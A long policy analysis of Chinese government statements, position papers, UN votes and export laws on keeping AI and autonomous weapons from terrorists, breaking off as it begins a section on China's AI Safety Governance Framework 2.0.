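# Chinese government statements on keeping AI and AI weapons from terrorists

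## Who speaks for China on AI, and what a statement can commit it to

Since 2021 the Chinese government has set out its views on governing artificial intelligence (AI) in position papers, in an initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, in speeches at the United Nations and in its own accounts of the 2026 talks with the United States. Some of these texts deal with AI in general, others with weapons, and a few mention terrorists. If Washington wanted to work with Beijing to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, which of these statements could it build on?

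Officials often run together problems that call for different remedies, so their wording needs careful reading. The speaker matters too. News reports may present both a speech by Xi and a spokesperson's reply to a journalist as "China's position", but the two differ greatly in value to a negotiator.

### Misuse, acquisition and military use

Terrorist misuse means that terrorists use an AI system, usually a civilian one, to plan, prepare or carry out harm. The usual example is asking a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon. Representatives of five disarmament agencies discussed such technologies in October 2024, and C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) describes the concern that programs such as ChatGPT may make it easier for terrorists to find instructions for making weapons. This was a warning about a risk, not a report of an actual case. The remedies lie mostly with the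 companies that run the models and the governments that regulate them, which can test a model before release, filter its answers and watch for suspicious accounts.

Non-state acquisition means that a non-state actor, a person or group that acts for no government, comes to possess an AI weapon or capability. Such actors include terrorist organisations, criminal gangs and lone attackers. An insurgent group acquires an AI weapon if it captures or buys an autonomous weapon, such as a drone that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Guarded depots, export licences and checks on the final buyer are older remedies for this problem, but they work less well when a group acquires an AI model that helps to make or direct a weapon. Nobody can lock up an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. A group that downloads one to steer its drones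 has both acquired a capability and misused civilian software.

The use of AI by armies is a third matter, and it takes up most of the diplomacy. A United Nations report gives the example of decision support systems, software that helps commanders interpret information and choose what to do. The same report notes that the versatility of military and security AI attracts "both State and non-State actors". But the rules that diplomats propose for armies, such as human control over weapons and respect for the laws of war, apply to governments. Terrorist groups will not follow them, and a government that accepts them is not thereby promising to keep AI or AI weapons from terrorists.

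Chinese documents do not always make clear whether they are concerned with AI spreading to terrorists or to other states. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urges states to "reduce proliferation risks" from military AI. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it, and the ministry does not say which recipients it has in mind. The phrase could refer to terrorists, another country's army, or both.

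### Rank and commitment

Analysts of Chinese politics rank official statements by the position of the person or body that issues them. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, puts the Communist Party's general secretary first, a post that Xi holds together with the presidency. Next come the premier and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, then ministers and the rest of the Politburo. Among institutions, a statement in the name of the government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which in turn outranks what the ministry's spokesperson says at a press conference. Godwin and Miller drew up this ranking to interpret threats of military force during crises. It can also help identify who is speaking on AI policy, but it is a less reliable guide to how much they mean what they say.

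Some evidence suggests that the general secretary's statements are the best single guide to what other official sources say. A comparison of foreign policy statements from China Focus found that the general secretary's statements differed least from those of other official sources, and the premier's differed most.

By this measure Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 outranks any ministry paper on the subject. Within a week, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Despite its rank, the initiative makes no firm commitment. Circulation makes a text official and easy to cite but creates no obligation, and the initiative's wording is mild, with China saying it would "like to suggest" what countries "should"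 do.

A position paper ranks lower but usually contains more. The foreign ministry writes it for a particular negotiation and has time to choose the wording. China submitted its 2021 paper on military AI to the arms talks in Geneva, and the ministry wrote its 2025 document in response to a General Assembly resolution. Chinese ambassadors' statements at the UN also go on record before other governments, but they are shorter and tied to the day's agenda.

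Readouts need more suspicion, because a readout is one government's own account of a meeting and the other side need not have agreed to it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report from September, comes close to one. Its summary calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which describes the mood of the talks. Godwin and Miller caution that Chinese officials vet what Chinese media publish of a leader's words, but not foreign versions of them. An American president's report of what Xi agreed to is therefore evidence about the meeting, but not a Chinese commitment.

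A spokesperson's answer is the lowest level of official statement. In September 2026, a questioner asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the AI dialogue between China and the U.S. would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Guo replied that China was willing to keep up the dialogue and that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Such answers help date a position, but they are poor evidence of priorities because the questioner picks the subject.

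Articles by scholars do not count as official statements. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, calls for the two countries to coordinate against malicious AI actors, which is closer to what Washington might want than much of the official language. But Wong teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong and does not speak for a ministry. According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), an article signed by an individual scholar generally carries less authority than commentary that a committee has written or approved.

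None of these texts is a treaty, but a state can sometimes bind itself by its own declaration. Under the *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), the work of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, this may happen when the declaration is public and shows a will to be bound. Other states may then rely on the declaration and demand that the state honour it. The 2023 initiative and the 2025 document are public, but it is hard to find a will to be bound in either, because a sentence about what "all countries" should do expresses a hope and does not commit China to doing it.

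The value of these statements is political. An American official can quote Xi's words to a Chinese counterpart, who will find them hard to disown and may welcome them as a way to justify an agreement.

### The forums

Three UN settings come up repeatedly. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. In November 2026, for example, the review conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

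The General Assembly's First Committee, in New York, handles disarmament for the whole UN membership. It can pass resolutions by majority vote, but these are only recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members, and China and the United States are among the five with a veto. Unlike the First Committee, it can impose duties on every state, but it has so far done little of that kind on AI. Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a non-binding joint statement on AI and international security that four Council members issued at the end of 2025.

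For years governments discussed military AI almost entirely as a question of autonomous weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates wider interest in AI in the military domain to 2023. Both discussions were mainly about what armies do, which helps explain why texts written for these meetings devote so little space to terrorists.

### Resolution 1540 as a yardstick

The UN Security Council's earlier attempt to keep a whole class of weapons from terrorists, *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, shows what a firm commitment looks like. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council first declared their spread a threat to international peace. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, that finding allowed the Council to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and set binding rules. China, which could have vetoed the resolution, voted for it.

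States have three main duties under the resolution. They must not give any form of support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, transport or use these weapons or their means of delivery. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from doing any of this and that also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. They must also control the materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports, with penalties for violations. The Council set up a committee to follow progress and asked every state for a first report within six months.

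The resolution does not mention AI and applies to it only when it is used in connection with one of the three kinds of weapon. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a nerve agent breaks the laws every state must have, because those laws forbid making the weapon by any method. A self-guiding drone built to spray the agent is also covered, since "means of delivery" include unmanned systems "specially designed for such use". The resolution does not cover a similar drone loaded with ordinary explosives.

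The resolution requires states to control "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, but only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers it or it appears on a national control list. An AI model that could help design a pathogen therefore falls under the resolution only if a government or an export-control group has listed it. China could in principle bring such a model under the resolution's controls by adding it to its own control list, without a new treaty or an American signature.

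People who work on Resolution 1540 have begun to treat AI as part of their job. The UAE Mission to the UN warned the Security Council in March 2023 that non-state actors could misuse AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. In an interview published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), an official said that barriers to sensitive technology were falling and that governments first had to understand how new tools can serve both civilian and military purposes. AI was also a central theme of a forum on export controls that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). These discussions do not change the resolution's text. The next opening for change is a comprehensive review due by December 2027, which the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026) presents as a chance to recommend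 ways of strengthening the resolution.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke at the same Council briefing in March 2026. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that he called non-proliferation "a global challenge" and stressed multilateralism and the legitimate security concerns of all countries.

Even under this standard, each state largely judges for itself which measures are "appropriate" and "effective". Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) notes that by March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report and 157 had named a national contact point, but the committee's panel of nine experts had only six members. Disagreement among the large powers about the committee can also slow progress, even under a binding text. The experts need the committee's approval for their proposals, and any member can object. In November 2025 the United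 States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

### Five questions for each text

Resolution 1540 suggests what to look for in China's statements on AI.

1. Does the text name non-state actors? The resolution defines them and refers to the UN's own list of terrorists. "Misuse" or "proliferation", with no one attached, could mean almost anybody.
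2. Does it concern AI in general, or weapons? A sentence about civilian AI may support work on chatbots and open-weight models while offering nothing on stolen drones. A sentence about weapons may do the reverse.
3. Does it bind China to act at home? The grammar usually gives this away. "China will" license, inspect or prosecute is a commitment; "all countries should" is advice.
4. Does it propose a mechanism? This could be as modest as a contact point or a reporting deadline, but without something of the sort neither government can tell whether the other has done anything.
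5. Does it address the United States, or all countries? An appeal to everyone gives Washington no particular role, and a Chinese official can answer an American proposal by referring it to the UN. An offer made to Washington directly is easier to take up, though it leaves out every other country where a terrorist might find a model or a weapon.

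## The 2021 position paper and China's statements on AI weapons

Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented a position paper on military AI to a CCW review conference in Geneva on 13 December 2021. It was China's first paper on the subject, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. China had already submitted papers on autonomous weapons, but this one dealt with military uses of AI in general. The foreign ministry was still citing the paper in 2025.

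### The eight headings

The ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) first discusses trust between countries, strategic stability and the danger of an arms race. It then sets out, under eight headings, what countries should do.

| Heading | What China asks of countries |
|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop military AI prudently and do not seek "absolute military advantage" |
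| Military policies | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony |
| Law and ethics | Keep new weapons within the laws of war and prevent their "misuse and malicious use" |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control, so that people can suspend them at any time |
| Research and development | Show self-restraint, hold humans responsible and train operators |
| Risk management and control | Regulate military AI by level of risk and reduce its "proliferation risks" |
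| Rules-making | Work towards a universal regime through talks open to all |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries govern AI and keep technology open to every country |

The paper does not use the words "terrorist" or "non-state actor". It mentions private groups only as partners, stating that China welcomes companies, research institutes, social organisations and individuals to help govern AI. The ministry does not discuss theft, smuggling or resale, through which an armed group might get an AI weapon.

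### Could "malicious use" and "proliferation" mean terrorists?

Both phrases can reasonably be read to include terrorists. "Malicious" doesn't normally describe a soldier's mistake, and a government that must prevent malicious use of its weapons presumably has to stop others from stealing them. "Proliferation" usually covers spread to armed groups as well as states. The South China Morning Post reported that Li called for greater oversight to reduce the risk of proliferation when he presented the paper.

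The context counts against reading "malicious use" as a reference to terrorists. The phrase appears in a sentence about the laws of war, between a request to reduce collateral casualties and a warning about indiscriminate effects, so it most naturally describes what an army does with its own weapons. The ministry used it in much the same way four years later in its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), which asked countries to prevent "indiscriminate killing and injuring and malicious use" of AI weapons right after asking them to respect humanitarian law. That statement opens with a complaint about the "illicit transfer" of conventional weapons, so Chinese diplomats had a phrase for weapons reaching the wrong hands but did not apply it to AI.

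The meaning of "proliferation" is harder to settle. Much of the paper concerns rivalry between major powers, which suggests that the ministry meant the spread of military AI to other states. But under the last heading, China defends the right of all countries to technological progress, and a government that dislikes technology barriers between states might well worry more about armed groups than about another army acquiring military AI. This argument is not decisive, because China claims that right alongside "peaceful uses", and military use is not a peaceful use.

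In an October 2024 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported further discussion of the "misuse of Improvised Explosive Device by non-State actors". Its remarks on autonomous weapons, shortly before in the same statement, did not mention non-state actors. This difference may only reflect what was on the agenda, since homemade bombs are a typical weapon of insurgents. Still, it is hard to argue that the ministry left terrorists out of its remarks on autonomous weapons because it thought they were too obvious to mention.

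So "malicious use" probably concerns armies, while "proliferation" could include terrorists. An American negotiator could cite the proliferation clause, and a Chinese counterpart could agree that it covers terrorists without contradicting the paper, but the American could not insist on that reading.

### The clause on national security

Under the paper's last heading, the ministry asks countries to oppose "overstretching the notion of national security" and to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. It names no government, but the complaint fits the United States best. For example, as CNA noted in the same newsletter, American companies had needed an export licence since 2019 to send technology to SenseTime, then China's largest AI company.

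China has since raised the complaint in the General Assembly through a resolution on the peaceful use of technology. The First Committee approved the 2024 version by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In that debate, China's representative answered the argument that export controls affect less than 1 per cent of world trade. He said that this small share can include the cutting-edge equipment that poorer countries need to catch up.

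The committee approved another version at the end of October 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the resolution urged states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The full Assembly then adopted it, and the ministry again criticised technology barriers, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026).

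None of this protects terrorists, because China is defending the rights of countries, and refusing a drone to an armed group takes nothing from any country. But to keep goods from terrorists, officials may have to refuse sales to countries where terrorists could get them, or to companies that could resell them. Beijing could call an American list of such countries and companies the overstretching it opposes, but it would find a UN list much harder to dismiss.

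### Does the paper restrain anyone?

The technology site The Next Web gave one of the harshest verdicts in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), calling the position paper "gibberish" and complaining that nothing in it restricts machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. That goes too far, since the ministry writes that weapon systems "must be under human control". But the critics are right that the paper only gives advice. The ministry offers no inspections, deadlines or penalties, and announces no change in China's own weapons programmes.

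The Next Web also quoted the analyst Megha Pardhi, who thought Beijing wanted to look responsible and might fear it could not catch up with its rivals. This is a guess about motives. Even if it is correct, a country that fears falling behind may have a real interest in common rules.

The paper's general language can be defended against critics because such language is normal in an opening proposal. Zhao (2021) described the paper as the first of its kind under the convention in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, a report in the state-run China Daily. General language is harder to excuse in the later texts, because the ministry had years to add detail and still did not mention terrorists.

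### A narrow definition of autonomous weapons

China's stance on autonomous weapons predates the position paper and has shifted more. In 2016 China supported a binding protocol on their use, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Its paper of April 2018 dropped that support, according to the legal site Lawfare, yet within days its delegation called for a ban. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the ban would cover only the use of fully autonomous weapons, and that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the day China called for the ban.

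A ban on use alone would still let states make, store and sell the weapons. An armed group seeking them would look to stockpiles and sales.

In 2018 China also proposed a definition with five features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* lists and describes as somewhat narrow. China kept them in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), as the marks of an "unacceptable" weapon:

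- It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any stage of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China suggests a treaty ban on weapons with all five features. An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, and each country would decide how to regulate it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's publication on the talks, Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could leave non-lethal weapons out of the ban, and China defended treating the five features as a set.

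None of the five features concerns who holds the weapon, and the 2022 paper does not mention acquisition by non-state actors. Few weapons that terrorists could plausibly obtain would meet the definition. A drone that picks its own targets falls outside the ban if it has an off switch or cannot learn. Terrorists' access would depend mainly on how countries guard and sell the weapons outside the ban. For those weapons, China recommends training, human oversight and exchanges of experience between governments, but says nothing about storage or sales.

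China was not alone in this neglect. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018) criticised the talks for it. One of the centre's experts had warned governments in 2015 that terrorists might acquire such weapons, and Elon Musk and a group of AI developers had given the same warning in an open letter.

China's choice of forum partly explains the silence. Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that the General Assembly gives states room to discuss matters that do not fit squarely into the CCW's mandate, including proliferation. China nevertheless calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons, and repeated this in its November *Working paper* (2025). It also criticised the "irresponsible transfer" of conventional weapons in that paper, but did not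 connect the phrase to AI or to armed groups.

### Votes in New York

Other governments have written warnings about non-state actors into General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, and China has abstained on two of these resolutions. The first, in 2023, contained a warning about proliferation "to non-State actors". Boulanin records that the First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with China among the eight countries that abstained. A year later the Assembly added "unauthorised recipients" to the warning. The vote was 166 to 3, with China among 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

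The following year's vote gives a better idea of why. The sponsors kept the warning in the fourth paragraph of the preamble to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the First Committee voted on that paragraph separately. According to the United Nations voting record, 143 countries, including the United States, voted in favour, none voted against, and China and seven others abstained.

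China probably abstained on the paragraph naming non-state actors to keep its distance from the resolution as a whole, because it wants the subject to stay in Geneva. It also abstained on the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and on one recognising the contributions of UN bodies, the Red Cross and others. Abstaining on the non-state actors paragraph is therefore weak evidence that China objects to naming them.

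China's record on military AI in general supports that explanation. The first resolution on the subject, in 2024, also included a warning about proliferation to non-state actors. It passed the First Committee by 165 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions, and the United Nations does not list China among the countries that opposed it or abstained. In 2025 the United States turned against the follow-up resolution because it feared a "global governance regime" for AI. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) lists all five opponents, and China is not one of them.

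China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote its April 2025 document in reply to the 2024 resolution. The document mentioned "proliferation risks" without explaining them, and it left out non-state actors even though the resolution had named them. The ministry said that measures against proliferation risks should not hinder innovation or peaceful uses. It also asked all countries to improve their domestic laws, but the stated purpose was to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, and the document did not mention keeping AI from anyone in particular.

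China's 2026 statements follow the same pattern. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the ministry's arms control department, told the First Committee in October that military AI needed human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), China Daily's account of the speech, does not mention non-state actors.

China has led neither the push for a treaty in Geneva nor the opposition to it. The ministry said in 2025 that China supports negotiating one "when the conditions are mature". When 128 countries agreed on a draft text in September 2026, a group that funds work on the issue named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

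### The REAIM summits

Governments have also met outside the UN at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in September 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

Supporters of the Seoul document, including the United States, stressed the need to keep AI from helping states or non-state actors, "including terrorist groups", to spread weapons of mass destruction. China did not endorse the document, and so passed up wording on terrorists that Washington had already accepted. But there is little reason to think this wording put China off, since the clause was one of many and the document also dealt with human control over nuclear weapons.

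### What Chinese export law says about terrorism

Chinese law addresses terrorism more explicitly than China's diplomatic statements do. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires licences for listed military goods and listed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter must also apply for a licence before selling an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or should know, that it may be used for terrorism. Officials reviewing an application consider the final buyer and the intended use, among other things. If a foreign buyer uses controlled goods for terrorism, officials can blacklist the buyer and stop further sales.

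The drone rules are stricter, and they bind Chinese companies. In September 2023 China began to require export licences for certain drones and for parts such as engines and infrared cameras. Exporters also may not sell civilian drones that do not need a licence if they know, or should know, that the buyer will use them for terrorism, for military purposes or to spread weapons of mass destruction. The government kept this ban when it lifted temporary limits on some consumer drones in September 2024.

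These rules are much closer to the domestic laws that resolution 1540 requires for weapons of mass destruction than the position paper is. They also show that Beijing accepts export controls in principle and objects mainly to how other countries use them. Yet its diplomats have said little about the rules. In its 2025 statement to the First Committee, the ministry called China "prudent and responsible in arms export matters" but did not mention the terrorism provisions.

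The ban depends heavily on what the seller knows, and a manufacturer that supplies a foreign wholesaler may have no reason to suspect who will buy the drone next. A licensing officer can at least ask for a buyer's name when a drone crosses a border. An open-weight model may have no buyer, so the rules are much better suited to stopping drones than the software that could steer them.

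## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and its sentence on terrorists

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a text of about two pages on AI in general from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions terrorists in one sentence. China's main papers on AI weapons do not mention them. Xi Jinping announced the initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme.

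The sentence on terrorists does not seem to have been a priority. On the day of the speech, a spokesperson set out the initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). They included AI for the good of humanity, testing by level of risk, rules based on consensus and help for developing countries, but nothing about terrorists.

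Five days later, Zhang sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated under five General Assembly agenda items. These included the treaty banning biological weapons and the criminal use of information technology, but none was about terrorism. The choice of the treaty suggests that Chinese diplomats already saw a connection between biological weapons and AI, although the initiative does not mention biological weapons.

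### What the sentence asks for

In the sentence, China proposes that "we" should cooperate to stop the "misuse and malicious use" of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups".

China does not define "we". Elsewhere in the initiative it addresses all countries but also welcomes companies, research institutes and individuals as partners, so the word could mean governments or practically everyone. China assigns no duty to anyone in particular. "Misuse and malicious use" is just as broad. China gives no examples, and the phrase could cover a recruitment video, a fraud or a plan to make a nerve agent.

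The wording can extend to AI weapons, because a terrorist who launches a self-guiding drone is using AI maliciously. But China asks only for action against the use of AI and does not address how a group gets the drone.

In the next sentence, China calls on "all countries, especially major countries," to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using military AI. Prudence would presumably include securing these weapons, but China does not say that it includes keeping them from armed groups. Neither sentence therefore explicitly covers non-state groups acquiring AI weapons.

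The initiative names non-state actors, as Resolution 1540 does and the 2021 position paper did not. It has no equivalent of the resolution's requirement for domestic laws, its reporting process or its committee.

### Open source, coercive measures and a UN institution

In the initiative, China says much more about access to AI than about terrorists. It wants countries to share knowledge and to make AI technologies publicly available "under open-source terms". It opposes both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and trade restrictions that one country imposes by itself. It also supports talks at the UN on setting up "an international institution to govern AI".

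The call for open source is in tension with the sentence on terrorists, because they can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else. A government could reasonably favour sharing most models while withholding a few dangerous ones, but China does not make that distinction in the initiative. It came closer in the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology and calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities. The ministry did not explain what makes a technology sensitive.

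In *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, Eto, a China specialist at Japan's Institute of Geoeconomics, points out that Xi chose a forum of mostly developing countries and presented the initiative from their point of view. Eto also found the document short and lacking in depth. A promise of access to AI mattered more to that audience than a plan against terrorists, which helps explain the initiative's emphasis. The initiative makes no offer to Washington.

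### Whom Beijing counts as a terrorist

"Extreme forces" is a literal translation of the Chinese *jiduan shili*. Chinese officials have long spoken of "three forces" (*san gu shili*) that threaten the country: terrorism, separatism and extremism. In 2001 China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed a convention against all three. The initiative keeps terrorism and extremism but replaces separatism with organised crime. This makes the sentence easier for other countries to accept, since nearly every country has joined the UN treaty on organised crime, but few would promise to help another government against separatists.

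China's domestic rules often treat terrorism, separatism and extremism together. The 2001 convention covers separatism only when it is violent, but China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, go further. As Eto quotes them, they forbid content "inciting separatism" and content "advocating terrorism or extremism" in the same clause, along with content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. The 2015 counter-terrorism law also defines terrorism broadly, as advocacy or acts that use violence, sabotage or threats for political or ideological ends.

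A chapter on Chinese practice in a March 2026 report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy uses "non-state actor" even more broadly, to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorist groups. It also lists attempts to split the country alongside terrorist attacks as threats to national security. This is one scholar's usage and does not bind the government, but an American negotiator should not assume that Chinese counterparts mean the same thing by "non-state actor".

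Officials have applied such broad terms widely in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. China has suffered terrorist attacks, including one in 2014 when attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station. But the regional government's 2017 rules against extremism also listed face-covering veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of it. The authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in what they call vocational training centres. In 2022 the UN human rights office criticised the vagueness of China's definitions and concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the findings and defended its policy as lawful counter-terrorism.

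China and the United States also disagree about particular groups. China and the Security Council list the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a terrorist organisation, according to China Daily. China complained at the UN that the Syrian army had given the group's leader a senior rank, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States removed the group from one of its terrorist lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed.

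A shared pledge against terrorist misuse could hide this disagreement until the first request for information. American officials might sign the pledge with a chemical attack in mind, and Chinese officials might then cite it to ask an American company for a Uyghur activist's chatbot conversations. If the request were refused, Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking its word.

But some threats are terrorism under any definition. Both governments regard Islamic State as a terrorist organisation, and could act against an Islamic State plot to release a pathogen without first settling the status of Uyghur groups. Resolution 1540 avoids the problem by forbidding every non-state actor to make biological weapons, whatever its cause. Resolution 1566, which China and the United States both voted for in 2004, describes terrorism mainly by what people do, such as killing civilians or taking hostages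 to spread terror or coerce a government. Officials would have much less to argue about if an agreement listed forbidden acts instead of "extreme forces".

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, adds a Chinese argument for this narrow approach. She writes that governments broadly agree that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is unlikely but would be extremely serious. She wants them to specify which AI risks concern national security, so that the term does not become so broad that it prevents cooperation.

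This answer does not work for propaganda, where the dispute is about the content itself. That is a large gap, because propaganda is one of the better-documented terrorist uses of AI. The Tsinghua report recounts that after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video with an AI-generated newsreader. Both governments would call that video terrorist material, but they would probably disagree about a video calling for Xinjiang's independence.

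### The sentence before and after 2023

Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, had already linked AI to terrorists in July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, according to the United Nations record. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), from a conference in Shanghai, used the initiative's wording. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu used similar words in the Security Council in September 2025. He is quoted below from a United Nations machine transcript, which may not match the official record exactly.

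| Text | Who might misuse AI | What should be done |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's speech, July 2023 | "terrorist or extremist forces" | No specific action; misuse "will pose a significant threat" |
| Xi's initiative, October 2023 | "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups" | "We should work together to prevent and fight against" misuse |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | "terrorists, extremist forces, and transnational organized criminal groups" | "We will work together to prevent" the use of AI "for illegal activities" |
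| Ma's speech, September 2025 | "terrorist groups, extremist forces, and transnational criminal networks" | The Security Council should "promote joint international response" |

The Shanghai Declaration lists nearly the same culprits as the initiative. It uses "will" where the initiative uses "should", which sounds like a firmer promise, but it is unclear who is making it, because the declaration names no signatories and ends by hoping for "positive responses from governments". Premier Li Qiang spoke at the conference (Chinese government, 2024), and *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes the declaration as a way to extend and carry out Xi's initiative. The declaration therefore has China's official backing, but other states did not accept a duty by attending. The phrase "illegal activities" also raises the problem of definition again, since activities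 that are legal in one country may be illegal in another.

Ma's version is the most useful to a negotiator because he addressed the Security Council, which could make a response binding. He asked it to pay attention to terrorist misuse and promote a joint response, but he did not propose a resolution or say what the response should be. Other speakers in the debate were more direct about weapons. Algeria's foreign minister, for instance, wanted clear rules to keep new kinds of arms away from "non-state armed groups".

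Michael Kratsios, the American speaker, spoke immediately after Ma. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over the governance of AI, according to the same UN transcript. A narrow measure against terrorists would not require centralised control, and the United States has supported Resolution 1540 for years. But Ma had presented preventing terrorist misuse as part of a larger system of AI governance under the UN, which made his proposal harder for Washington to accept.

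Later Chinese statements on AI do not always repeat the sentence. In October 2024 Ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that terrorist organisations use the internet to recruit, raise money and plan crimes. He then discussed deepfakes and military AI without connecting either to terrorists (Fu, 2024, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). At a Council meeting on AI that December, he spoke of hackers, data fraud and the "risk of proliferation" in military AI, but the United Nations record of his speech does not mention terrorists. The 2025 action plan does not mention them either, though it proposes making AI services traceable to prevent "misuse and abuse".

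Like every Security Council member, China sits on the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which in October 2022 adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies, including drones. At a Council debate on counter-terrorism in Africa in January 2025, China's UN ambassador warned that terrorism was making a comeback and pointed to worsening conflicts, political instability and economic decline (Fu 2025, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

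The 2026 remarks are less specific about who might misuse AI. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, quoted at length from a speech Xi had given in Shanghai the month before. The quoted passages call for attention to "all kinds of intrinsic and derivative risks" and for permanent human control of AI. In his own words, Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, urged countries to guard against "misuse and malicious use". The 2023 initiative also used this pair of terms, but Sun did not connect them to terrorists.

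### Biological, chemical and cyber weapons

The most specific Chinese language on terrorists and AI comes from technical experts. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. One of the bodies writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the other handles computer emergencies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that specialists from universities and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework.

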